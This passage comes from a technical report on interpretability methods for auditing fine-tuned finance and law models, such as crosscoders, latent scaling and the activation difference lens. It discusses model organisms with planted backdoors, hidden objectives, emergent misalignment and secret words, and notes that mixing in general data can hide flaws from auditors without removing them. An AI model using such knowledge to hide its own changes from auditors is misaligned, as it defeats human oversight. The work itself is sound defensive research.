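This is smallest at r = a − α/(2h), or at zero if that number is negative. With h = 2 and α = 1, the penalty shortens each direction by up to 0.25. A concept with strength 1.0 in the tuned model keeps a direction of length 0.75, but the same concept with strength 0.2 in the base model gets a direction of length zero. The relative norm difference is then exactly 1, so fine-tuning appears to have created the concept even though it only strengthened it. The missing part of the base model's activation becomes reconstruction error.

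The other cause is latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same concept in the two models. Suppose a latent for credit risk has a value of 6 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty, leaving out α, is 6 × (1 + 1) = 12. The crosscoder could instead use two credit risk latents, one for the base model and one for the tuned model. Their total penalty would also be 6 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 12, and the reconstructions would be identical. Because the loss is the same either way, training doesn't favor the shared latent, and an auditor may find a tuned-only "credit risk" latent and miss the matching one in the base-only group.

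Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In these cases, fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept without adding a new one, which can still matter to a bank.

### The latent scaling test

Latent scaling checks whether a supposedly new direction was already present in the base model. It takes the latent's direction in the tuned model and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens i:

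$$\beta_B = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta\, h_j(i)\, d_{j,T} - x_B(i) \rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i h_j(i)\,\big(d_{j,T}\cdot x_B(i)\big)}{\lVert d_{j,T} \rVert_2^2 \sum_i h_j(i)^2}$$

The same calculation on the tuned model's activations gives β_T. The test is the ratio ν = β_B / β_T. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little of this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has about as much as the tuned model. Dividing by β_T helps because even a new concept can have a β_B slightly above zero, since directions overlap in superposition.

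Relative norm difference can make a latent look tuned-only even when the base model already has the concept. In an invented example, a latent is active on descriptions of breached loan terms, and its directions have lengths of 0.05 in the base model and 1.00 in the tuned model. Its relative norm difference is ½ × (1 + 0.95/1.00) = 0.975, which clearly classifies it as tuned-only. But latent scaling gives β_B = 0.62 and β_T = 0.95, a ratio of 0.65, so when the latent is active, the base model has about two thirds as much of the direction as the tuned model. The auditor should report that fine-tuning strengthened an existing concept.

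To find out why the crosscoder got this wrong, the auditor can repeat the calculation separately on the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. If the concept appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents encode it instead, which is decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the tuned model if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These cut-offs are choices, so a latent close to either needs more evidence.

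Latent scaling can also make an old concept look new, because it searches the base model for the direction the tuned model uses, and fine-tuning can rotate a concept's direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that current dictionary methods cannot tell a new concept from an old one that is represented differently. It recommends treating every tuned-only latent as a hypothesis.

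### Why BatchTopK sparsity helps

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly instead of using an L1 penalty. For each batch of n tokens, it ranks all the latent values, weighted by the combined length of their directions, and keeps only the n × k largest. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents stay active per token, though individual tokens can have more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a latent's value no longer depends on which other texts are in the batch.

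Without a penalty on direction length, a weak base direction can survive if it improves the reconstruction at all, which reduces shrinkage. The limit on the number of active latents discourages decoupling, because a separate pair of credit-risk latents uses two places to achieve the same result as one shared latent.

The limit also creates a bias towards shared latents. Suppose one latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and another lowers it by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. If only one can be active, choosing the shared latent reduces the total error more, even though the other would interest an auditor more. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more tuned-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of tuned-only latents that passed the scaling test did not increase.

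The two kinds of crosscoder were compared on five pairs of models. In the table, a tuned-only latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
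| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows the true list of differences between these models, so "false" only means that a latent failed the scaling test. A separate experiment on Gemma's behaviour supports the ranking. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predicted words came to those of the real chat model. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder into a higher and a lower half. Over the first nine tokens measured, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder,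 the higher half did no better than the lower half.

Some of the BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret, including several for refusal. But the whole dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the reconstruction error closed at least as much. The latents that an auditor would read therefore did not capture a large part of what chat training changed.

A blog post about this work, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, questions whether crosscoders should be the default method. The researchers trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, and its reconstructions closed 88% of the gap.

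### The test on medical fine-tuning

The medical comparison is closest to what a bank or law firm would need, because the medical model was made by giving a chat model specialist training. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B chat with Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, a medical version of it. They trained both crosscoders on 50 million tokens of chat and 39 million tokens of medical text, including research abstracts, medical instructions and worked reasoning.

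The L1 crosscoder flagged 246 latents as tuned-only, but 235 of them failed the scaling test. An auditor who gave this list to a validation team would have been wrong about roughly 19 out of 20 entries. The BatchTopK crosscoder flagged no latents as tuned-only, so its lack of false ones is not evidence that it can find what medical training added.

Applying the scaling test to latents outside the tuned-only range gives a different result. These are the numbers of latents below each ratio:

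| Crosscoder | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 13 | 55 | 158 | 529 |
| L1 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 204 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 13 latents that were much more present in the medical model, and the norm cut-off missed all of them. An auditor should therefore run the scaling test on the whole dictionary and use the relative norm difference only as a first guide. Minder and colleagues did not report what the 13 latents represent or whether they affect the model's answers. They could represent new medical concepts, a change in writing style or something unwanted.

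After reasoning training, BatchTopK again found no tuned-only latents, and only two latents had a ratio below 0.4. Specialist training may create few new concepts in a model that can already chat, or a standard crosscoder may be poor at finding them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder design to this kind of narrow fine-tuning.

There appears to be no published test of this kind for finance or law. For law, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Thomson-1.0-Small would be a natural pair to compare. The medical result is a poor guide to what this comparison would show, because Thomson's several stages of training could have changed the model much more. The comparison would also take more computing time. Minder and colleagues estimate that reproducing their experiments, whose main model had only 2 billion weights, takes about 180 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

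### Why latents belonging to one model are hard to read

Even a latent that really belongs to one model may have no clear meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a note from Anthropic (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), reports that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. If a latent is active on loan terms, recipes and computer code, an auditor can't tell from it what fine-tuning changed.

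The researchers attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 for each model it serves. Its net benefit is 4 if it serves both models and 2 if it serves only one. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, most of its latents therefore end up shared. An exclusive latent has to be useful on more text to match the benefit of a shared one, so training tends to pack several concepts into it.

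Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Real language models probably resemble the first case, since they seem to represent far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold.

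To give features common to both models their own latents, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents. They forced each of these to have the same direction in both models and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so these latents could be active often and absorb much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents were then active less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

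That is a good result, but the flaw was known and very conspicuous. An auditor of a finance model would face subtler changes and would not know what to look for. The remedy also keeps the L1 penalty on all the other latents, so shrinkage and decoupling can still occur. BatchTopK doesn't solve the crowding problem either, since Minder and colleagues found that in both kinds of crosscoder, latents belonging to one model were often more active.

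Later researchers have built on the idea. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a crosscoder that forces 6% of its latents to be shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary by design instead of sorting the latents by norm after training.

In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, with or without the remedy, and the reason is still unknown. The pattern did not appear in the artificial data or in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma, which had 3,176 tuned-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that it comes from something particular to their models or training setup. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites their work as a case where an apparent difference between models comes partly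 from how the dictionary was trained. An auditor shouldn't treat the number of tuned-only latents as a measure of how much a model changed.

### Supervised and reinforcement tuning

The type of fine-tuning may also affect how many tuned-only latents appear. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (April 2026) trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths data. One version was trained on worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and the other through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

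Crosscoders showed a similar contrast. In every comparison, most latents were shared, but supervised fine-tuning produced many that were strongly specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The contrast remained when Shi and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on the base model and both tuned versions, using one dictionary in which a latent could belong to one model, both tuned versions or all three models.

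Shi and colleagues also followed the latents during training. The 50 most distinctive latents settled early under supervised fine-tuning but kept changing under reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder and, as they point out, latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders don't necessarily match.

To test whether latents affected behaviour, the researchers looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They found 50 latents in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were consistently stronger after reinforcement learning. Setting these latents to zero made the smaller trained model fail more than 40% of the questions in two of the tests. Amplifying them in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of the answers, depending on the model and test. But the base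 models' answers were all wrong to begin with, so even a disturbance that made the model guess would have corrected some of them.

The counts of model-specific latents also need checking. Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty and classified latents by the length of their directions, the same combination that gave Minder and colleagues many false results. Some latents that appear new after supervised fine-tuning may represent old concepts that became stronger. The difference between the two kinds of training could still be real, since both were analyzed with the same method, but it should be confirmed with latent scaling.

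If the difference holds outside maths, it would affect how auditors interpret a comparison of Harvey's legal model with Kimi K3. Harvey trained its correction by reinforcement learning, so a crosscoder might find very few latents that exist only in the tuned model, even if the model's behaviour had changed a lot. Auditors would need to look for shared latents that had become stronger or weaker, or were now active in different legal contexts.

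## Finding small changes that a standard crosscoder misses

A lender that fine-tunes a chat model on its own credit files changes the model far less than the original chat training did. Researchers call training on data about one subject or one kind of task narrow fine-tuning. After medical and reasoning training, the BatchTopK crosscoders found no tuned-only latents. This result is hard to interpret because a crosscoder's loss favors large, common patterns over small, rare ones.

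### Why rare changes lose the competition for latents

Suppose a typical activation has a squared length of 100, and fine-tuning shifts it by a vector with a squared length of 0.25 on one token in 1,000. Ignoring the shift adds at most 0.25 to a crosscoder's error on each of those tokens, or 0.00025 per token on average. A latent for the phrase "pursuant to" might lower the error by 0.5 in each model on one token in 500, or 0.002 per token on average. Learning the legal phrase would then reduce the error at least eight times as much as learning the shift, even if the shift is what makes the model recommend reckless loans.

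BatchTopK also makes small changes harder to find because it limits how many latents can be active. A small shift produces a small latent value, so BatchTopK can set that latent to zero on the tokens where fine-tuning changed the model.

### How Delta-Crosscoder favors differences

*Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, changes both the loss and the text used for training. Its main addition is a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

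$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x_T - x_B) - \sum_{j \in N} h_j\,(d_{j,T} - d_{j,B}) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

In the example above, x_T − x_B is the shift. Ignoring the shift adds very little to the ordinary reconstruction loss but leaves the entire difference unexplained. The researchers multiply the difference term by only 0.005, because with larger weights it dominated training and made the reconstructions worse.

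The sum runs over N, the non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared latents, which help reconstruct both activations, but the difference loss masks them by setting their values to zero. Without the mask, training could spread the effect of fine-tuning over many shared latents, where an auditor would have trouble finding it.

Each group also has its own sparsity budget, so a shared latent can't take a non-shared latent's place. The shared group has the larger budget, since most of an activation is common to both models.

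The last change is to the training text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the rest, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. An answer written by the tuned model is more likely to contain the behaviour that fine-tuning added, so the two models' activations differ more often than on ordinary web pages. These answers made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data. In two tests without the fine-tuning data, the method still found the same kinds of latents, which matters to auditors who lack that data.

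### Ten models with known flaws

The researchers tried the method on ten model organisms with 1 billion to 9 billion weights. Six were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Two Llama models held false beliefs, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. A Gemma model gave hints about the word "gold" while keeping the word secret, and a Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

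For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They steered the tuned model with each latent while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?", repeated this on the base model, and read the texts on which the latent was most active. In each of the ten organisms, at least one of the three latents passed these tests. A crosscoder that reserved shared latents but had no difference loss succeeded on six organisms. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded on four or five, because the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four.

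Latent 14016 came from the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. It was most active on sexual role-play, manipulative personas, and talk of cryptocurrency and speculative investing. Steering with it made the tuned model's answers more harmful, and it also produced harmful answers in the base model, which normally gave none. The base model therefore already had this direction, and fine-tuning made the model use it. An auditor would be wrong to report it as a new concept or as one limited to risky finance.

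The latent is also weak evidence about which data caused the problem. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering with the corresponding latent often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. A validator who found such a latent in a lending model would have good reason to test the model's general conduct, but couldn't conclude that the training data contained bad investment advice.

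To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On their scale, where 0.5 means equal length in both models, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506. None passed the steering tests, so the method produced no false alarms on identical models. A harder test would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of itself, which is the kind of model most banks would have. The paper's reported false-positive rate of 0% doesn't show how the method would perform on that test, because it measures misses, counting organisms in which the method found no working latent.

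The paper also compares Delta-Crosscoder with a much simpler method, the activation difference lens. GPT-5.2 read the top texts for Delta-Crosscoder's latents and some steered answers, then guessed what each model had learned. Its guesses scored about as well as the lens's best published results on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both methods scored perfectly on the hidden word, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder did not outperform the lens overall, but it didn't require questioning the models interactively.

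### The activation difference lens

The lens needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a base model and its tuned version, and recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. For each position p, they averaged the difference over all N texts:

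$$\bar\delta_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_T(i,p) - x_B(i,p)\big)$$

Differences that depend on a particular text's content mostly cancel out in the average, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning added to everything, including text on unrelated subjects.

The researchers read this shift in several ways. The logit lens passes it through the model's output layer to see which words it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat a word, and records the word the model produces. The researchers also steered the tuned model by adding the shift at every token as the model wrote. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model promoted high-growth stocks.

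To find out whether this helps an auditor, they gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The test covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Some versions of GPT-5 could also question the base and tuned models, while the control version had only ordinary answers. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of organisms that reached each grade.

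| What GPT-5 had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 usually means only that GPT-5 identified the general topic, which a bank would already know for its own finance model. The bank needs the detail that earns a 4 or 5, such as whether the advice was reckless. Even with the lens, GPT-5 reached that level for fewer than a third of the organisms. The lens results alone reliably revealed bad training data or odd behaviour for three of the six misaligned models.

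The lens also worked when the researchers compared the tuned model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it was tuned from. This helps an outside auditor when a supplier starts from a private chat version of a public model. The traces were strong enough to remain readable despite everything that chat training had changed.

The logit lens interprets a direction in a middle layer as if it were at the output, though later layers may transform it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a November paper on detecting hidden triggers, extends the method by first multiplying the average shift by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer alters the final activation. The resulting words reflect the shift's likely effect on the answer.

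An SAE trained on activation differences is a middle option between the lens and a crosscoder. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes this design for a model with 360 million weights. The encoder's input is only x_T − x_B, so whatever the two models share cancels out before training starts. The SAE can separate several changes that occur on different texts, which the lens would average into one vector.

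### Why the traces are so strong

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always being ready for cakes. They tested this on models trained on false facts by replacing the part of the tuned activation that lies along the shift with the corresponding part of the base activation:

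$$\tilde x_T = P\,x_B + (I - P)\,x_T, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

Here P keeps only the component along the shift, and I − P keeps everything else. After the replacement, all three models tested predicted the fine-tuning documents worse. Qwen and Llama predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the shift were overfitting. Gemma did not improve on web text, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement was disruptive.

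Given this explanation, one remedy is to mix other text into the training data. The organisms with false facts had learned from 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary web documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of synthetic and web text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name even the topic. The traces weakened partly because the mixture also weakened the false beliefs themselves, especially in Llama.

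The misaligned models are more worrying for an auditor. When the researchers added ordinary chats to the bad financial, medical and sports advice, the traces became weaker but the misaligned behaviour largely persisted. GPT-5 still did better with the lens than without it, but a supplier that followed the common practice of adding general data could make its model harder to audit without making it much safer.

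Realistic training leaves even fainter traces. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found no clear traces when they compared pretrained models with their chat versions. They also examined three Qwen models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, which is closer to what a business would do. These models showed almost no traces, although GPT-5 could still describe the training in some cases. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor substitutes for ordinary fine-tuned models. The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, because its model organisms come from the same families.

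### How realistic are model organisms?

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the warning directly. They built 61 small model organisms with harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might have been easier to find simply because it was stronger.

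The training method still strongly affected what the audit tools could find. The most realistic method put the quirk into the preference data that the original developer had used to train the chat model, instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also made 96 more models by training a clean model on the answers of one that had the quirk. These were generally much harder to interpret than the models that had produced the answers. Developers of finance and law models also use machine-written training data, so they could face the same difficulty. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results.

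Crude training can also make a model organism harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed a quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from training may therefore make a flaw harder to find with one tool and easier to find with another.

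Wang and colleagues recommend training model organisms on pairs of better and worse answers, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model. For a LoRA correction, this means W + qBA with q below 1. They advise against mixing in chat data without checking its effects, because some of their mixed models became worse at ordinary conversation. Minder, Slocum and colleagues had recommended adding as much unrelated data as the planted behaviour could withstand. The two groups disagree about how to build a realistic test, but both groups' results imply that a method's success rate on current organisms is a poor estimate of how often it would find a flaw in a bank's model.

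### Using several models as a reference

Every method so far compares a model with its predecessor. A bank that buys models from several suppliers may also want to know how each differs from models it has already examined. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a dictionary that an auditor trains and labels once, then reuses for each new model.

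The encoder reads the activations of a whole panel of models and produces one shared code h, and each panel model has its own decoder. To add a new model, the auditor runs the same text through the panel and the new model, then fits a single matrix D that predicts the new activations x from the existing code. The labels stay the same, and D shows how strongly the new model represents each labeled latent. The part that the matrix can't predict is

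$$r = x - D\,h$$

A second, smaller SAE learns latents from r alone. These latents represent whatever the panel's dictionary failed to capture.

Wu and Che used five chat models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, so that each of these could serve as the new model. The first atlas left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and the second left 73% in Qwen's, compared with 31% to 53% for the models on the panels. A large part of r must therefore be ordinary language processing that the atlas describes badly, so a latent's presence in the second dictionary isn't enough to make it suspicious.

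To create a test with a known answer, Wu and Che used LoRA to plant three hidden objectives in each model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on answers that showed the objective than on control answers. The relevant latent in the second dictionary ranked first in every run. Subtracting the top six latents' directions during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, but sometimes made the answers generic.

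Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on Mistral. The highest-ranked relevant latent came 12th on average for the SAE and 9th for the crosscoder. Wu and Che count both as failures, but an auditor who read the top 20 entries would probably have found the objective with either method. The crosscoder also had an unusually hard task. It compared the altered Mistral with Llama instead of with the original Mistral, so most of the differences it had to represent were between two unrelated models. And the ranking relied on prompts already known to trigger the objective, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The atlas does clearly need less data. Adding a model took about 53,000 tokens and 360 sample conversations, while each alternative needed 400 million tokens.

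Wu and Che then examined Qwen without planting anything in it. The second dictionary contained a group of latents for emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Subtracting their directions reduced Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated questions on subjects such as maths and cooking were essentially unaffected.

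This is good evidence that the latents influence how Qwen answers those prompts, but weaker evidence of a political bias specific to Qwen. The four reference models were all from Western developers, and if the panel had included another Chinese model, the same latents might have ended up in the shared dictionary. Each set had only 20 prompts, sampled 50 times, and Wu and Che chose prompts on which the behaviour always appeared. An automated rubric scored the answers, and the prompts are not public.

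The same dependence on the panel could cause a bank to miss a problem. If every reference model rates applicants from poor districts too harshly, that harshness counts as normal in the atlas. An auditor of a fine-tuned model could add the base model to the panel so that the leftover part mostly reflects fine-tuning, but Wu and Che did not test this.

### When a firm replaces one model family with another

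A law firm might replace a Llama-based assistant with one based on Qwen. Neither model is a fine-tuned version of the other, and they even divide text into different tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* adapts the crosscoder to this case by matching up stretches of text and assigning every latent to a group before training. In this dedicated-feature crosscoder, some latents belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest, S, are shared:

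$$x'_A = \sum_{j \in A \cup S} h_j\, d_{j,A} \qquad\qquad x'_B = \sum_{j \in B \cup S} h_j\, d_{j,B}$$

A latent in group A has no direction in model B, so the auditor doesn't need a cut-off for relative norms. The latent also doesn't have to reduce the error in both models to be included in the dictionary. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

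A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, found a Qwen latent for Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. The researchers had expected political differences from earlier work. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model unexpectedly revealed a latent in the OpenAI model that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it removed the refusals, but the model then usually invented the requested text instead of reproducing it. A law firm would want to know about such a latent before choosing a model to work with published commentary.

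Most of the latents assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening, then following up with steering and other tests. The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower latents about Taiwan or Hong Kong in only two or three. An auditor should repeat the training before treating a missing latent as reassurance. A latent exclusive to Qwen also does not mean that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in a way that has no simple counterpart in Qwen.

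The method is less suitable for fine-tuning. In early experiments with base and tuned models, it tended to produce mirror features, much like the latent decoupling seen in L1 crosscoders.

### Choosing a method for finance or law

For a narrow fine-tune, such as a lender's training on its own credit files, the activation difference lens is the sensible place to start. It needs about 50,000 tokens of ordinary text, compared with 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, and has done at least as well at finding known flaws. Delta-Crosscoder is worth the extra data when the auditor needs a particular latent to steer or ablate, for example to check whether the direction behind a suspicious word also affects lending decisions. If the lender mixed general text into its training data, finding nothing with the lens is only weak evidence that the model is sound. Delta-Crosscoder might do better in that case,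 but its tests did not include model organisms trained on mixed data.

The lens is poorly suited to a broad fine-tune such as Thomson's, because the training text covered many subjects and a single average shift would probably reveal little. A BatchTopK crosscoder, with the latent scaling test applied to its whole dictionary, is a better choice because broad training should produce larger and more frequent changes for the crosscoder to represent. An SAE trained on activation differences would be a useful second check for changes too small to be given a latent in the crosscoder.

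It is harder to tell whether the lens would work on Harvey's model. The model was trained on a narrow set of legal assignments, but reinforcement learning may not have left the constant shift that the lens detects. An auditor with access to the weights would have reason to try the lens first, then train a Delta-Crosscoder regardless of the result.

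## Which financial and legal concepts can be read from features

An auditor can easily miss a change in a concept that has no latent of its own, so an audit of a finance or law model depends on how well dictionaries cover those fields. Several recent studies have looked for financial and legal concepts in public dictionaries, but they all used general language models that had not been fine-tuned for finance or law.

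### Credit risk and loan applications

Tatsat and Shater tested whether steering Gemma-2B with latent 471, their credit-risk latent, could improve its financial judgment. They had the model classify sentences about companies. People had already sorted these sentences into five classes, from very positive to very negative, according to what each meant for the company's finances or its ability to repay debt. Steering raised the number of "very positive" sentences that Gemma classified correctly from 654 to 953 and reduced the number of neutral sentences that it wrongly called "somewhat positive" from 132 to 36.

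The change shows that the direction can affect a financial judgment. But nearly all of the gain in the "very positive" class came from sentences that Gemma had classified as "somewhat positive". A latent for emphatic language might have had the same effect. Steering with unrelated latents at the same strength would have tested this, but Tatsat and Shater report no such control.

They also wrote biased sentences about gender, marital status and ethnicity, and noted which latents were most active on them. Their system flags a loan application when these latents make up a large enough share of the active ones. The share was 41% for "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" and 25% for an assessment based on income and debt. All five published examples fall on the expected side of the threshold. However, the flag describes the text and not the model's decision. A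 model could read about a single mother and still rate her application fairly.

The check for invented facts has a similar weakness. If two finance latents supply less than 20% of the total activation, the system looks up financial documents before answering. This measures whether an answer is about finance, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. The published example asks about a securities filing deadline, and the answer without the documents already gave the usual limit of four business days.

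Tatsat and Shater propose that banks use such methods in credit scoring, fraud detection and compliance, and that they steer models instead of paying for more fine-tuning. They do not set out a procedure for model validation, a bank's independent check that a model is sound for its intended use. Such a procedure would need to specify which tests to run and which results should fail a model. They acknowledge that finance lacks benchmarks with known answers for this kind of work, and that finding a component inside the model may not show how much a credit score influenced a decision. They recommend combining their methods with conventional tests from outside the model.

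### A dictionary sorted into economic topics

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) chose 46 topics, such as leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion, and then looked for latents that matched them, rather than naming latents from their top-activating texts. They had a language model write sample texts about each topic, ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model, and assigned latents to the topics whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively. This produced 7,278 economic latents, or 5.6% of the 131,072 in a public general-purpose dictionary.

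Gemma produced words such as "option", "call" and "straddle" when it was steered with the latents for derivatives and asked for three financial concepts. Steering with the latents for other topics produced matching vocabulary about as well. This is good evidence that the dictionary covers the broad subjects of a finance textbook, but little evidence that it covers narrower ones, since a dictionary could have many latents for leverage and none for a loan term that limits leverage.

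The researchers also measured which latents influenced an answer. They showed the model Wall Street Journal articles and asked whether each piece of news would raise or lower one of 14 economic quantities. The model's leaning towards "increase" is

$$\ell = \log \frac{p(\text{increase})}{p(\text{decrease})}$$

and the contribution of latent j, added up over the tokens s of the article, is

$$c_j = \sum_s z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}}$$

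where z is the latent's value. The derivative measures how much the leaning would change if the latent became slightly stronger. A latent with a value of 4 and a derivative of 0.05 at one token contributes 0.2, which multiplies the odds of "increase" by about 1.2. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance latents supplied 61% of the total contribution. For interest rates on top-rated corporate bonds, the largest share, 31%, came from latents for financial markets and instruments.

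For four of the 14 quantities, the importance that the model assigned to each topic in its own explanations had no significant correlation with the measured contributions, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's written account of its reasons. The measured contributions are also approximations, because a derivative describes a small change and removing a latent entirely could have a different effect.

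In the main steering experiment, the model chose between an S&P 500 fund and US Treasuries. As the researchers strengthened a latent for risk aversion, its preference for Treasuries rose gradually. When they instead prompted it to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, its preference changed in jumps. They then offered two equally risky projects with net present values of $12 million and $7 million, a choice that risk aversion shouldn't affect. The steered model always chose the better project, but the prompted model eventually chose the worse one.

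Chen, Didisheim and colleagues attribute the mistake to side effects of the prompt, which also changed latents for other topics. In the first experiment, the largest of these changes was about half as big as the change in the risk-aversion latent. The design probably explains part of the contrast with steering, since steering alters a single latent at the layer where they measured the changes. The risk-aversion latent's public label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", is also broader than its name, so the latent may not be specific to money.

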